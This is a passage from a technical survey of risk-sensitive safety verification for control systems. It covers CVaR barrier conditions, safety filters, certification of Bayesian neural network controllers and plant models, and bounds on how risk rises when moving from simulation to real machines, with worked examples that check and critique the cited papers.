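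Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, compute safe sets for whole runs. A starting state belongs to the set if the CVaR of the largest loss along the run is at most a chosen limit. They define these sets both for a given controller and for the best possible one. To avoid recording the largest loss so far, they use an upper bound. If L(x_t) is the loss at step t, then for any γ ≥ 1

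CVaR_α(Z) ≤ (1/γ) · ln( (1/α) · E[ e^(γL(x₀)) + … + e^(γL(x_T)) ] ).

The proof has three steps. First, the largest of the exponentials is at most their sum, so Z is at most ln(sum)/γ. Second, the logarithm is concave, so the CVaR of the logarithm is at most the logarithm of the CVaR. Third, the CVaR of a positive quantity is at most its mean divided by α.

The bound holds for any controller, including a neural network. The expected sum does not depend on α, so one computation gives the bound for every α. Chapman and colleagues tested the method on a thermostat that should keep the temperature between 20 and 21 °C for an hour, in 12 steps. At γ = 20, the largest value they used, a temperature that stayed at exactly 20.5 °C would have a true loss of −0.5, but the bound would be −0.22 at α = 0.05 and −0.03 at α = 0.001. Raising γ reduces this error, but the bound then approaches the worst possible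 loss. A companion paper, *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (2021), solves the problem without this approximation.

### The CVaR barrier condition

Ahmadi and colleagues require, for some constant k between 0 and 1 and at every state x,

CVaR_α(B(x⁺)) ≤ k·B(x).

As before, B is at most 0 on the safe set and positive outside it. From a safe state, the average of B over the worst next states must be at most 0. (The paper uses h = −B, so the tail average of h must be nonnegative.) From an unsafe state, the average of B over the worst next states must be less than the current value of B, so the controller has to bring the system back.

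Two properties of CVaR extend the condition to later steps. For the first two steps it states that

CVaR_α(B(x₁)) ≤ k·B(x₀) and CVaR_α(B(x₂) | x₁) ≤ k·B(x₁).

CVaR is monotone, so taking the CVaR of both sides of the second inequality preserves it. The factor k can move outside because CVaR scales with the loss. The nested CVaR of B(x₂) is therefore at most k times the CVaR of B(x₁), and so at most k²·B(x₀). By induction, the nested CVaR of B(x_t) is at most k^t·B(x₀), which is at most 0 if the run starts in the safe set.

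The second inequality must hold for every x₁ that can occur, including unsafe ones. The proof fails if the system can reach an unsafe state from which no available action can bring it back.

To certify a given network u, one can insert its command into the condition. If the noise takes finitely many values wᵢ with probabilities pᵢ, it is enough to show at every state that

t + Σ pᵢ·(B(f(x, u(x), wᵢ)) − t)+ / α ≤ k·B(x).

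Here t can be any number and can vary with x. The function (·)+ is a ReLU, so a tool such as α,β-CROWN could check this inequality over boxes of states, as it does for ordinary barrier certificates. The experiments below instead use CVaR conditions to choose or correct actions while the system runs.

### Filtering actions at run time

A safety filter takes an existing controller's proposed action and finds the closest action that satisfies the barrier condition. The controller can be a neural network. The guarantee covers the network and the filter together, and holds only as long as the filter finds such an action.

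#### A walking robot

Ahmadi and colleagues applied a filter to the steps of Cassie, a two-legged robot, in a detailed simulation. The filter used a simple linear model of walking and treated the difference between this model and the simulation as noise. The team estimated the range of the noise from several hours of simulated walking and drew samples from that range. It treated the samples as equally likely, so the resulting CVaR depends on that assumption as well as on the data.

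In one scenario, the robot walked into a wall 1 metre ahead under the original controller. With α = 0.999, where CVaR is almost the mean, it stopped at the wall but still violated the requirement. With α = 0.1, it kept its distance. In two further scenarios, one with a slanted wall and one with walls on both sides, α = 0.5 was enough. The paper shows example runs but no violation rates, so these results illustrate the filter but don't test its guarantee.

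The printed optimisation problem contains an error. Its formula for CVaR averages the highest values of h, which are the safest outcomes. The solver can also satisfy the constraint with any action by making an auxiliary variable large. Cassie did change course in the simulations, so they presumably used a different formula.

#### Risk control barrier functions

*Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems with Stochastic Uncertainty* (Singletary, Ahmadi and Ames, 2022) gives the correct formula and extends the condition to any coherent risk measure. The paper tests the condition on a simulated cart-pole whose cart had to stay on one side of a line. A filter based on the mean often let the cart cross. With α = 0.01, the cart stayed safe throughout the run shown. Each action took about 0.7 milliseconds to compute.

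#### When only the mean and covariance are known

*A Risk-Aware Control* (Kishida, 2023) uses worst-case CVaR in the barrier condition. For a safe set with flat sides, the filter only has to solve a quadratic program, which is fast, but an ellipsoidal set requires a semidefinite program. If no action satisfies the condition, the filter allows a violation and penalises its size, and the guarantee does not hold while it does so. In tests on an inverted pendulum with α = 0.3, the filter had to allow violations for the ellipsoid but not for the sets with flat sides. The pendulum stayed in the safe set in every run shown, while a filter that ignored the noise often let it leave.

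#### Crowds

A small α can leave a robot in a crowd with no permitted action. *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the smallest α that permits an action at each step, up to a limit based on α = 0.5. It also enlarges the safety distance around an obstacle when the obstacle and the robot approach each other. The table shows results from 120 simulated arrangements of five moving obstacles that did not avoid the robot. CrowdNav++ is a learned controller without a filter.

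| Method | Reached goal | Collided | Permitted action at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive α, enlarged distance | 91.7% | 5.8% | 100% |
| Adaptive α, fixed distance | 85.9% | 13.3% | 100% |
| α = 0.01, enlarged distance | 68.1% | 0.7% | 68.9% |
| α = 0.99, enlarged distance | 74.1% | 5.2% | 79.3% |
| α = 0.01, fixed distance | 0.8% | 0% | 0.8% |
| CrowdNav++ | 83.3% | 16.7% | – |

The low collision rates at fixed α are partly misleading. In those rows, the first two percentages add up to the third, apart from rounding, so runs in which the filter found no permitted action apparently count as neither successes nor collisions, even though a real robot would still have to act.

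#### Inputs that act late

In many machines, a command affects the position only after several steps. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Liu and Belta, 2025) extends the condition over those steps and adds adjustable variables that make a permitted action easier to find. Liu and Belta simulated a wheeled robot passing a round obstacle in 50 steps. At α = 0.1, their method avoided the obstacle within the robot's steering limits, while simpler versions needed wider limits to finish the run. They represented the noise by 20 equally likely samples, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is the average of the two worst samples.

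### What the condition guarantees for a whole run

From a safe state, the condition limits the probability of leaving the safe set in the next step to α. The probability of staying safe for T steps is therefore at least (1 − α)^T, and the probability of leaving at some point is at most

1 − (1 − α)^T.

For α = 0.01 and T = 100, which is five seconds at 20 steps a second, the formula gives 63%. To limit the probability to 0.1% over 100 steps, α must be about 0.00001. A filter with 20 equally likely noise samples cannot represent such a small tail, because its CVaR is the worst sample at any α of 0.05 or less. In the crowd experiment, successful runs lasted about 131 steps on average, and with α as high as 0.5 the formula gives practically 100%. The measured collision rate of 5.8% does not follow from the guarantee.

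A loop can satisfy the condition and still fail often. Suppose that at each step, independently of the past, a vehicle is 0.1 metres outside its corridor with probability 0.004 and otherwise 0.1 metres inside. Let B be the distance outside the corridor, counted as negative when the vehicle is inside. At α = 0.01, the CVaR of B at each step is 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = −0.02 metres. With k = 0.2, the condition holds both inside and outside the corridor, and the nested CVaR of B is negative at every step. Over 100 steps, however, the vehicle leaves the corridor in 33% of runs, and the whole-run CVaR at α = 0.01 is +0.1 metres.

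If the noise distribution is known, the barrier condition can give a much better bound than this formula. In Kishida's pendulum test with a single flat boundary, k is 0.8. Let s be the standard deviation that the noise adds to B in one step. For α = 0.3, worst-case CVaR adds a safety margin of 1.53s, so the filter ensures that

B(x⁺) ≤ 0.8·B(x) − 1.53s + noise.

Repeating this inequality gives an upper bound on B whose average settles at −1.53s/0.2, or −7.6s. The distance from the boundary is therefore five times the margin, whereas Kishida gives it as the margin itself. The standard deviation of the bound is at most s/0.6, so the boundary is about 4.6 standard deviations away. With the simulation's Gaussian noise, the probability of crossing the boundary at any of the 800 steps is below 0.2%, whereas the general formula gives practically 100%.

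#### Nesting can approach the worst case

Nested CVaR can also be far too strict. At each step, CVaR can multiply an outcome's probability by up to 1/α, so over T steps the factors can multiply to 1/α^T. A single CVaR at tail fraction α^T allows the same maximum factor, so nested CVaR at α can equal whole-run CVaR at α^T but never exceed it. For α = 0.1 and ten steps, α^T is one in ten billion. Suppose the loss is 1 if a gust with probability 0.1 at each step occurs at all ten steps, and 0 otherwise. Its nested CVaR is then 1, while its whole-run CVaR at α = 0.1 is one billionth.

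The effect is also large for ordinary noise. If a vehicle drifts by independent Gaussian steps with standard deviation s, its position after 100 steps has a standard deviation of 10s. At α = 0.1, the whole-run CVaR of this final position is 17.5s, while the nested CVaR is 175s because it adds the single-step CVaR, 1.75s, at each of the 100 steps. A controller prevents this build-up if it pushes the vehicle back at each step, as the barrier condition requires near the boundary.

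Chapman and colleagues use the same relation in reverse. They propose a risk measure that uses the tail fraction α^(1/T) at each of T steps, and show that it never exceeds whole-run CVaR at α. For α = 0.01 and 100 steps, the fraction per step is 0.955, so each step is close to a plain average. Dynamic programming gives an upper bound on this measure for sums of costs. Because the measure can be smaller than CVaR, this bound does not certify a CVaR limit.

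### When each form fits

The one-step condition does limit the severity of violations. If the vehicle in the corridor example strayed 0.3 metres outside instead of 0.1, with the same probability, the tail average would rise from −0.02 to +0.06 metres and the loop would fail the condition. The condition takes little computation to check, needs no fixed horizon and can use new information about obstacles or noise as it arrives. It suits run-time filters, especially where the system can recover from a small violation and the main concern is how large the next one might be.

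Whole-run CVaR suits certifying a finished controller for a task of known length. It is also the better choice when the largest violation in the run determines the damage. An engineer can use both whole-run and one-step CVaR by filtering actions with the one-step condition, then keeping the controller and filter unchanged while bounding their whole-run CVaR from fresh simulations. The simulations must include what the machine does when the filter finds no permitted action.

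## Controllers with random weights

Most of the methods so far certify a controller that always gives the same command in the same state. The safety of a Bayesian neural network (BNN), whose weights are random, depends on the weight distribution and on how often the machine draws new weights.

### How often the weights change

The literature contains three arrangements:

- **One draw per run.** The machine draws weights at the start and keeps them until the run ends. Within a run, the controller is an ordinary network.
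- **A new draw at every step.** The controller then acts like one with a noisy output.
- **A BNN as the plant model.** The controller is fixed, and the BNN predicts the next state from the current state and command. Its random weights represent the engineer's uncertainty about the plant.

Suppose a run lasts 100 steps and 1% of the weight distribution is bad, meaning those weights always give the wrong command. If the machine draws its weights once per run, it fails in 1% of runs. If it draws new weights at every step and a single bad command is fatal, it fails in 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, of runs. If it still draws new weights at every step but fails only after five bad commands in a row, the probability falls to about one in a hundred million, because five given steps are all bad with probability 10⁻¹⁰ and such a sequence could start at any of 96 steps.

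The CVaR changes just as much. If a failed run has a loss of 3 metres and a successful run has a loss of −0.5 metres, the CVaR at α = 0.1 is −0.15 metres with one draw per run. With a new draw at every step, it is 3 metres if one bad command causes failure and almost exactly −0.5 metres if failure takes five. Neither way of drawing is safer in general, so a simulation has to draw weights the same way the machine will.

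A manufacturer might also draw weights once per machine and never change them. In the example, 1% of its machines would then fail on every run, but an average over the fleet would hide this. The manufacturer can avoid this problem by certifying each network separately, like any other fixed controller.

Some BNNs average the outputs of many weight draws before acting. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* therefore distinguishes probabilistic robustness, which concerns the individual random networks, from decision robustness, which concerns the BNN's overall output. A controller that always averages the same 50 draws is a deterministic network about 50 times as large, so ordinary verification tools apply to it.

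### Safe weight sets

The weights of a Bayesian neural network usually have Gaussian distributions, so for most loops some extreme draw of the weights would cause a failure. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, argue that a small failure probability is not good enough for products sold in large numbers, such as cars. They look for a set of weight values from which no draw ever causes a failure, and the controller rejects any draw outside that set.

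The set of weights is a box in which each weight may differ from its mean by at most ε. The certificate covers every run in which all sampled weights lie in the box, so it holds whether the weights change at every step or stay fixed.

The verifier has to analyse all the networks in the box at once. This is fairly simple in the hidden layers because a ReLU output y is never negative, so a weight between m − ε and m + ε contributes between (m − ε)y and (m + ε)y to the next neuron. Summing these limits gives linear bounds on that neuron's input, which a mixed-integer solver can handle. The inputs to the first layer may be negative, so the encoding splits each into a positive and a negative part.

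The method uses counterexample-guided synthesis to learn a second, deterministic network as the barrier certificate. Once a value of ε passes, it tries a larger one, starting from the previous certificate. If time runs out, the printed algorithm returns "unsafe", although "unknown" would be correct.

Lechner and colleagues tested three plants without noise: an unstable linear system, an inverted pendulum and a collision-avoidance task with three state variables. For each plant, they trained one BNN with random weights in every layer and one with fixed weights in the first layer. Without retraining on counterexamples, the search failed for five of the six controllers. The full method certified all six, in 40 to 877 seconds.

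#### How much of the distribution survives

*Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports how much of the original weight distribution these boxes contain and compares them with the sets from its own method. The box sizes below are values of ε in standard deviations (σ) of the weights. For the paper's own method, the size is for the box around the mean, which is only part of the set.

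| Plant and random layers | Lechner: box size | Lechner: share kept | Zeng: box size | Zeng: share kept by whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, later layers | 2σ | 45% | 2.0σ | 93% |
| Linear system, all layers | 0.5σ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 2.3σ | 90% |
| Pendulum, later layers | 2σ | 45% | 2.4σ | 96% |
| Pendulum, all layers | 1.5σ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4σ | 82% |
| Collision avoidance, later layers | 2σ | 9% | 3.4σ | 99% |
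| Collision avoidance, all layers | 1.5σ | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.0σ | 95% |

The shares are tiny because there are so many weights. An interval of ±0.5σ contains 38.3% of the draws of one Gaussian weight, so the chance that 97 independent weights all fall in their intervals is 0.383⁹⁷, which matches the reported 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹.

A controller that draws all its weights together and rejects every set with a weight outside its interval would almost never accept a set. If the weights are independent, the controller can easily avoid this problem by drawing each weight separately from its own interval. However, restricting the weights makes it a different BNN. Truncating a Gaussian at ±0.5σ reduces its standard deviation to 28% of the original, so the certified controller loses most of the randomness meant to represent its uncertainty.

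#### Many small boxes

Zeng and colleagues keep more of the distribution by analyzing the safety of the plant separately from the BNN. They first fit a polynomial p(x) to the commands of the network with the mean weights. They then search for the largest γ for which a barrier certificate proves that every command between p(x) − γ and p(x) + γ is safe. This search is a sum-of-squares problem that involves the plant but not the BNN.

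The remaining work involves the BNN but not the plant. The method draws weights, puts a small box around each draw and checks whether every network in the box stays within γ of p(x) over the whole state space. For this check, it divides the state space into cells, compares the commands at each cell's centre and uses a Lipschitz constant to cover the rest of the cell. The safe weight set is the union of the boxes that pass. This set can have a much less regular shape than a single box, and adding a box does not require a new safety proof for the plant.

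On six nonlinear plants with two to seven state variables, the safe sets contained 95% to 98% of the weight distribution. The controllers were small, with one hidden layer of 16 neurons. Zeng and colleagues say that dividing the state space into cells is the main obstacle to efficiency.

The proof also assumes that the network updates its command continuously. A digital controller holds each command for a short time while the state x changes, so a command that was within γ of p(x) when issued may not stay within γ. Certifying such a controller would require a smaller γ or a bound on how far the state can move between updates.

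If the machine rejects draws outside the safe set, no run in the model enters the unsafe set, and CVaR is at most 0 at every α. Without rejection, a safe set that contains 95% of the distribution guarantees only that a run with one draw fails with probability at most 5%. If no loss can exceed 3 metres, the CVaR at α = 0.1 for such a run is at most 0.05/0.1 × 3 = 1.5 metres. With a new draw at each of 100 steps, the probability that all the draws fall in the safe set is only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

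### A BNN as the plant model

When nobody has reliable equations for a plant, an engineer can train a BNN on recorded motion and certify a controller against it. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, developed a method for this, and Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, extended it. The model is

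x⁺ = f_w(x, u(x)) + v,

where f_w is the BNN with weights w, u is the controller and v is Gaussian noise. The method computes a lower bound on the probability that the state reaches a goal within N steps without first entering the unsafe set.

It works backwards from the last step:

1. Divide the state space into cells. Give cells in the goal the value 1 and all others the value 0.
2. For each cell outside the goal, draw weights from the BNN's posterior and put a small box around each draw.
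3. Bound the next state for every state in the cell, every weight in the box and all noise up to a cut-off.
4. Accept the box if every cell that the next state could enter has a value of at least v₁, a threshold chosen for that cell.
5. Set the cell's new value to v₁ times the posterior probability of the accepted boxes times the probability that the noise stays below the cut-off.
6. Repeat from step 2 for the previous time step.

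The noise cut-off alone can make the bound loose. In the experiments, each noise component stays within the cut-off with probability 0.99. With four state variables, every step multiplies the bound by at most 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. A starting state ten steps from the goal therefore gets a bound of at most 67%, however good the controller is. A wider cut-off would raise this limit but also widen the set of possible next states.

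An engineer can also use the same recursion to choose the controller. For each cell and step, the program tries 100 actions and keeps the one with the highest bound. The theorem for this version mistakenly uses the upper end of each probability range, which can overstate the result. The certification formula uses the lower end, so running it on the finished controller gives a valid bound.

Wicker and colleagues tested controllers on a point mass with two position and two velocity variables, which has to steer around obstacles. They trained the learned controller with ordinary reinforcement learning and derived the optimised one from the recursion.

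| Obstacle layout | Controller | Success in simulation | Average certified bound | States with a bound above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | Learned | 79% | 21% | 64% |
| One obstacle | Optimised | 94% | 79% | 81% |
| Three obstacles | Learned | 81% | 19% | 48% |
| Three obstacles | Optimised | 94% | 60% | 62% |
| Zigzag | Learned | 82% | 19% | 19% |
| Zigzag | Optimised | 100% | 71% | 91% |

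The average bound covers the whole state space, including states from which success may be impossible, so the gap between this average and the simulated success rate is not due only to the bound being loose.

Some of the looseness comes from drawing too few weight boxes. For models 12 neurons wide, the average bound fell from 0.81 with one layer to 0.76 with two and 0.62 with three. Drawing more weights raised the three-layer bound to 0.87 and took 1.5 times as long.

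Certifying 50 steps took six hours on 90 logical processor cores, and optimising the controller took eight hours. The 2021 paper reports certificates for a 25-dimensional car model. Even two intervals per dimension would give 34 million cells, so a certificate for this model must use very coarse cells or cover only part of the state space.

#### Redrawing the plant

The recursion assumes that the model draws new weights at every step, as Wicker and colleagues state. This is convenient because the next state then depends only on the current one. But a real plant's physics stays the same from step to step. Any error in the engineer's estimate of a physical constant is therefore the same at every step and can accumulate, whereas errors redrawn at each step partly cancel.

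Suppose a current pushes the underwater vehicle sideways by the same unknown distance at every step, and the posterior for this distance is Gaussian with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. After 100 steps, the drift has a standard deviation of 100 centimetres, and the probability of ending more than 30 centimetres off course is 76%. If the model instead redraws the current at every step, the standard deviation is only 10 centimetres and the probability is 0.3%. A lower bound on safety computed with redrawn values is therefore not a lower bound for a plant with fixed but unknown constants.

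One could fix this by drawing one plant model per run and using it throughout. Backward recursion would then have to include the weights as extra state variables, which would add too many dimensions for a grid. Simulation can keep the same model for a whole run with no extra computation.

### RAC-BNN and the tail of a single output

The methods above prove safety or bound its probability. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead bounds the CVaR of a BNN's output. Its tool, RAC-BNN, analyzes a single pass through the network rather than a closed loop. It samples inputs and weights, computes the outputs, and uses them to estimate the set of possible outputs and the tail risk.

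#### The output polytope

RAC-BNN encloses the sampled outputs in a polytope, a region with flat sides. The user chooses the direction of each side in advance, and the tool places the side so that it touches the outermost sample. For n outputs and L sides, suppose that the number of samples N is at least

(1/ε) · e/(e − 1) · (ln(1/δ) + n + L).

Then, with confidence 1 − δ, a new output falls outside the polytope with probability at most ε. (Here e is Euler's number.) For two outputs, a 16-sided polytope and ε = δ = 0.05, this guarantee requires 665 samples.

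The polytope may miss up to 5% of the outputs, so it is not an over-approximation. A reachability tool that uses it as the set for the next step must account for the missing share each time. The 2024 abstract calls the approximation "sound", while the abstract of the 2025 conference version by Zhang, Wang and colleagues more accurately calls it "probabilistically sound".

#### The CVaR bound

To bound CVaR, RAC-BNN uses the type-1 Wasserstein distance W, which measures the average distance that probability has to move rather than the root mean square. For a scalar loss,

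|CVaR_α(true) − CVaR_α(sampled)| ≤ W/α.

This follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. If a loss changes by some amount, its excess over a threshold t changes by no more than that amount, so moving probability by an average distance W changes the mean excess by at most W. The formula divides the mean excess by α, so CVaR changes by at most W/α. A statistical bound on W completes the certificate, which has the form "sampled CVaR ± H".

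The most striking results are on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. The loss is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class, and it ranges from −1 (confidently right) to 1 (confidently wrong). Every figure in the table has a margin of ±0.1.

| Change to the images | Mean (α = 1) | Worst half (α = 0.5) | Worst quarter (α = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | −0.191 | +0.443 | +0.885 |
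| Rotation by up to 15 degrees | −0.119 | +0.525 | +0.964 |
| Contrast | −0.152 | +0.562 | +0.849 |

The classifier looks acceptable on average under all three changes, but it is confidently wrong in the worst quarter of cases. A similar BNN for handwritten digits stayed at −0.986 or lower throughout.

A plain error count would also have revealed this problem. The loss cannot exceed 1, so an average of 0.885 over a quarter of the samples means that at least 22% of all samples were misclassified. The CVaR also shows that the errors were confident, which matters if another part of the system acts only on confident outputs.

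Zhang and colleagues also compare RAC-BNN with BNN-DP, a tool that bounds the mean output of a BNN. For handwritten digits, BNN-DP took 25 seconds and returned an interval 1.57 wide, while RAC-BNN took 4 seconds and returned one 0.1 wide. The two intervals mean different things, because BNN-DP bounds the mean output over a whole set of inputs without sampling them, while RAC-BNN averages over randomly drawn inputs. RAC-BNN's result also holds only with a stated confidence, and the user sets the interval's width by choosing how many samples to draw.

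#### Checking the sample counts

For the handwritten digits, the paper lists 2,520 samples for a margin of ±0.1 at α = 1 and 95% confidence. Its bound on W comes from *High-Confidence Data-Driven Ambiguity Sets for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (Boskos, Cortés and Martínez, 2021). For the type-1 distance, they prove the bound only for data with more than two dimensions, but the loss here is one-dimensional.

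In one dimension, the formula's main constant is −0.29, which would make the expected distance between two distributions negative. Flipping the sign of one term in the constant changes it to 3.12 and reproduces the listed counts. Boskos and colleagues mention a valid way to handle low-dimensional data by embedding them in a higher-dimensional space. With three dimensions, the same margin would require about 20 million samples.

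A scalar loss does not need this formula at all. In one dimension, W is the area between the two distribution functions, so it is at most the range of the loss times the largest gap between them. The two-sided DKW inequality limits that gap, and the margin is at most H if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2(αH/range)²).

The loss has a range of 2, which gives these counts for H = 0.1 and δ = 0.05:

| α | Listed in the paper | Needed by the one-dimensional bound |
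|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,520 | 740 |
| 0.5 | 9,835 | 2,950 |
| 0.25 | 38,844 | 11,800 |

The paper's counts are therefore more than three times as large as necessary. Its ±0.1 margins would be valid despite the misused formula if the samples were independent.

#### Reused inputs and weights

The paper's description suggests that the sampled outputs were not independent. The paper draws several inputs xᵢ and several sets of weights wⱼ, then computes the outputs f(xᵢ, wⱼ) for pairs of them. Outputs that share an input or a set of weights are dependent, but both the polytope and the CVaR bound assume independence.

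Reusing inputs and weights can greatly increase the chance of missing a problem. Combining 50 inputs with 50 sets of weights gives 2,500 outputs. If 1% of the weight distribution is bad whatever the input, the chance that none of the 50 sets is bad is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, and then the problem appears in none of the 2,500 outputs. With 2,500 independent pairs, the chance of missing it would be about one in a hundred billion. The guarantee holds if the program draws a new input and new weights for every output.

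### Bounding CVaR over whole runs

Zhang and colleagues leave closed loops to future work. Treating a whole run as one sample is simpler, because applying RAC-BNN at each step would not bound the worst loss of a run.

Researchers have already done this for failure probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) puts BNN controllers in a driving simulator and estimates the probability that the car stays safe over a finite horizon. It compares three methods of Bayesian training and also measures the controller's uncertainty as the car drives, to help avoid collisions. Recording a loss for each run instead of a pass or fail extends this approach to CVaR:

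1. Fix the weight distribution, the times at which the machine draws new weights, and any rule for rejecting draws.
2. For each run, draw a new starting state, new noise and new weights, independently of all other runs.
3. Simulate the loop to the end of the horizon, redrawing the weights whenever the machine would.
4. Record one loss, and apply the DKW bound for simulated runs to the list of losses.

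Redrawing at every step does not yield extra samples, because 100 draws within a run still produce only one loss.

In the example with 1% bad weights and one draw per run, the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is −0.15 metres. If no loss can exceed 3 metres and exactly 1% of the simulated runs fail, it takes about 82,000 runs to certify with 95% confidence that CVaR is at most 0. Rejecting draws outside a safe weight set would make this sampling unnecessary, but only for plants small enough for the verification tools to handle.

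Some training methods, such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), sample weights from the posterior in a chain, so each sample depends on the one before it. To make the runs independent, an engineer can store the chain's samples as a list and pick one at random, with replacement, for each run. The certificate then covers a controller that picks from the same list in the same way, but not one that later draws from a longer chain.

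### When the posterior is wrong

A BNN's posterior is nearly always an approximation, and whether this undermines a certificate depends on the BNN's role in the loop. A BNN controller draws its commands from the distribution the engineer installed, so a bound computed for that distribution is valid even if the distribution approximates the true posterior poorly. A poor approximation may still make the controller perform badly.

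If the BNN models the plant, its posterior describes the real system, and an error in it can invalidate the bound. Wicker and colleagues note that their results hold only for the posterior used. They compared HMC with variational inference, a faster method that fits a Gaussian to the posterior and tends to underestimate uncertainty. In the layout with one obstacle, the estimated uncertainty about the plant was 5 to 10 times lower with variational inference than with HMC. The average certified bound for the learned controller was 0.399 with variational inference and 0.212 with HMC. The plant was the same, so a higher bound can result from an overconfident model.

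Suppose the reported variance is too small by a factor of 5 to 10, and an engineer leaves a safety margin of three reported standard deviations. For a Gaussian error, the model gives a failure probability of 0.13%. The margin is only 0.95 to 1.3 true standard deviations, so the true probability is between 9% and 17%.

A CVaR limit at α = 0.1 still bounds the mean loss if the assumed probabilities are too low by a factor of up to 10, but in this example they are too low by a factor of about 70 to 130.

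Even an exact posterior depends on the prior distribution and on the assumption that some setting of the network's weights describes the plant. The data may also leave out situations that matter. In the tests by Wicker and colleagues, training did not fully explore the space inside obstacles, so there was little data on how the point mass moves there.

An exact posterior probability of safety measures confidence that the real plant is safe, not how often it will fail. If 99% of the plants consistent with the data are safe under the controller, the engineer may be 99% confident that the real one is safe. But if the real plant belongs to the other 1%, it may fail on every run.

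## From the model to the real system

A certificate for a simulator covers the real machine only if the difference between the two is bounded. A real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, or a lidar beam may bounce off a shiny surface, making the measured distance far too long. Cleaveland and colleagues derive bounds on how much such differences can raise CVaR, and test them on the racing car and the underwater vehicle.

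### Two bounds on the rise in risk

Pair each run of the model with a run of the real system that has the same starting state and the same random influences. Suppose that the two states are never more than Δ apart at any step. Moving a state by Δ changes its distance to the unsafe set by at most Δ, so the safety margin of the run also changes by at most Δ. If Z is the loss in the model and Z′ the loss in reality, then Z′ ≤ Z + Δ for every pair. Because CVaR is monotone and translation invariant,

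CVaR_α(Z′) ≤ CVaR_α(Z) + Δ.

A single extreme pair can make Δ large. The other bound therefore treats the largest distance within a pair as a random variable Γ. Then Z′ ≤ Z + Γ, and subadditivity gives

CVaR_α(Z′) ≤ CVaR_α(Z) + CVaR_α(Γ).

This bound is at least as tight, because the CVaR of Γ cannot exceed its largest value. However, estimating the CVaR of Γ takes runs of the real system, and an engineer who has those runs could use them to estimate the real CVaR directly. The paired runs must also share their random influences. This is possible with two simulators, which can use the same random numbers, but not with a real system, where an engineer cannot control when a wheel slips. Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

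They also apply the bound with Γ to VaR, which is not subadditive. At α = 0.1, each of the two terms can be too low in 10% of runs, so their sum can be too low in up to 20% of runs and bounds VaR only at α = 0.2.

### Calculating Δ

If the real system has the same equations as the model and only the noise differs, Δ follows from Lipschitz constants. Starting from Δ(0) = 0, the distance between paired runs obeys

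Δ(t+1) = a·Δ(t) + c.

The factor a is the plant's Lipschitz constant for the state, plus the product of the Lipschitz constants of the sensor, the controller and the plant's response to the command. The term c accounts for the largest possible difference in the noise. After T steps, Δ is c(a^T − 1)/(a − 1), which grows exponentially with T if a > 1.

Suppose the plant is x⁺ = x + u + v, the controller is u = −0.5x, and the disturbance v differs between model and reality by at most 1 millimetre. Then a = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the bound Δ is 6.6 metres after 20 steps. But the controller halves any difference at every step, so the two runs are never more than 2 millimetres apart. The bound is loose because Lipschitz constants ignore the sign of the feedback, as interval arithmetic does.

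This growth does not occur if the loop is incrementally input-to-state stable. This means that two runs from the same start stay within γ(d) of each other, where d is the largest difference between their disturbances and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. In the example, γ(d) = 2d for any horizon. Every stable linear loop has this property, but it is hard to prove for a loop with a neural controller.

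Neither calculation covers errors in the equations themselves. For those, Cleaveland and colleagues estimate Γ from paired simulations.

### Six controllers for the racing car

The team trained six networks to steer the car from 21 lidar rays, in a simulator whose rays were accurate apart from a little noise. It then tested each one with two other lidar models. One drops five randomly chosen rays for the whole run, as a crude imitation of reflections. The other is a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained on real lidar data to produce readings for a given car position.

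The table shows CVaR in metres over the worst tenth of 50,000 runs for each combination, at a stated confidence of 95%. The last column shows the bound on CVaR with the learned lidar, derived from the dropped-ray value and the CVaR of Γ.

| Controller | Training simulator | Dropped rays | Learned lidar | Transferred bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.080 | 0.152 | 0.167 | 2.35 |
| 2 | −0.044 | 0.126 | 0.121 | 2.53 |
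| 3 | −0.030 | 0.201 | 0.184 | 2.06 |
| 4 | −0.079 | 0.106 | 0.152 | 2.23 |
| 5 | −0.056 | 0.095 | 0.106 | 1.75 |
| 6 | −0.044 | 0.078 | 0.103 | 1.63 |

Every controller passes the test CVaR ≤ 0 in the training simulator and fails it with both other lidar models. The ranking also changes. Controller 1 is best in the training simulator but second worst with the learned lidar, while controller 6 moves from near the bottom to best.

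Controller 4's results show why the tail matters. With dropped rays, it had the lowest VaR of the six controllers, 0.026, but only the third-lowest CVaR. With the learned lidar, it had the fourth-lowest value on both measures.

Of the three simulated lidars, the learned one was closest to the real lidar. For every controller, it gave a distribution of steering commands closer to that from real readings than the other two did. This comparison used only the first three seconds of each real run, when the car was mostly driving straight. For controller 5, the distributions from the learned and real lidar still looked quite different.

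#### Why the transferred bounds are so loose

To estimate Γ, the team ran 5,000 pairs of simulations. Each pair started from the same random state, with dropped rays in one simulation and the learned lidar in the other. The two cars in a pair ended up as much as 2.6 to 2.9 metres apart, depending on the controller. The transferred bounds are 11 to 21 times the directly estimated values. Even the best controller had a margin of only 8 centimetres in the training simulator, so any Δ above that would have ruled out a certificate.

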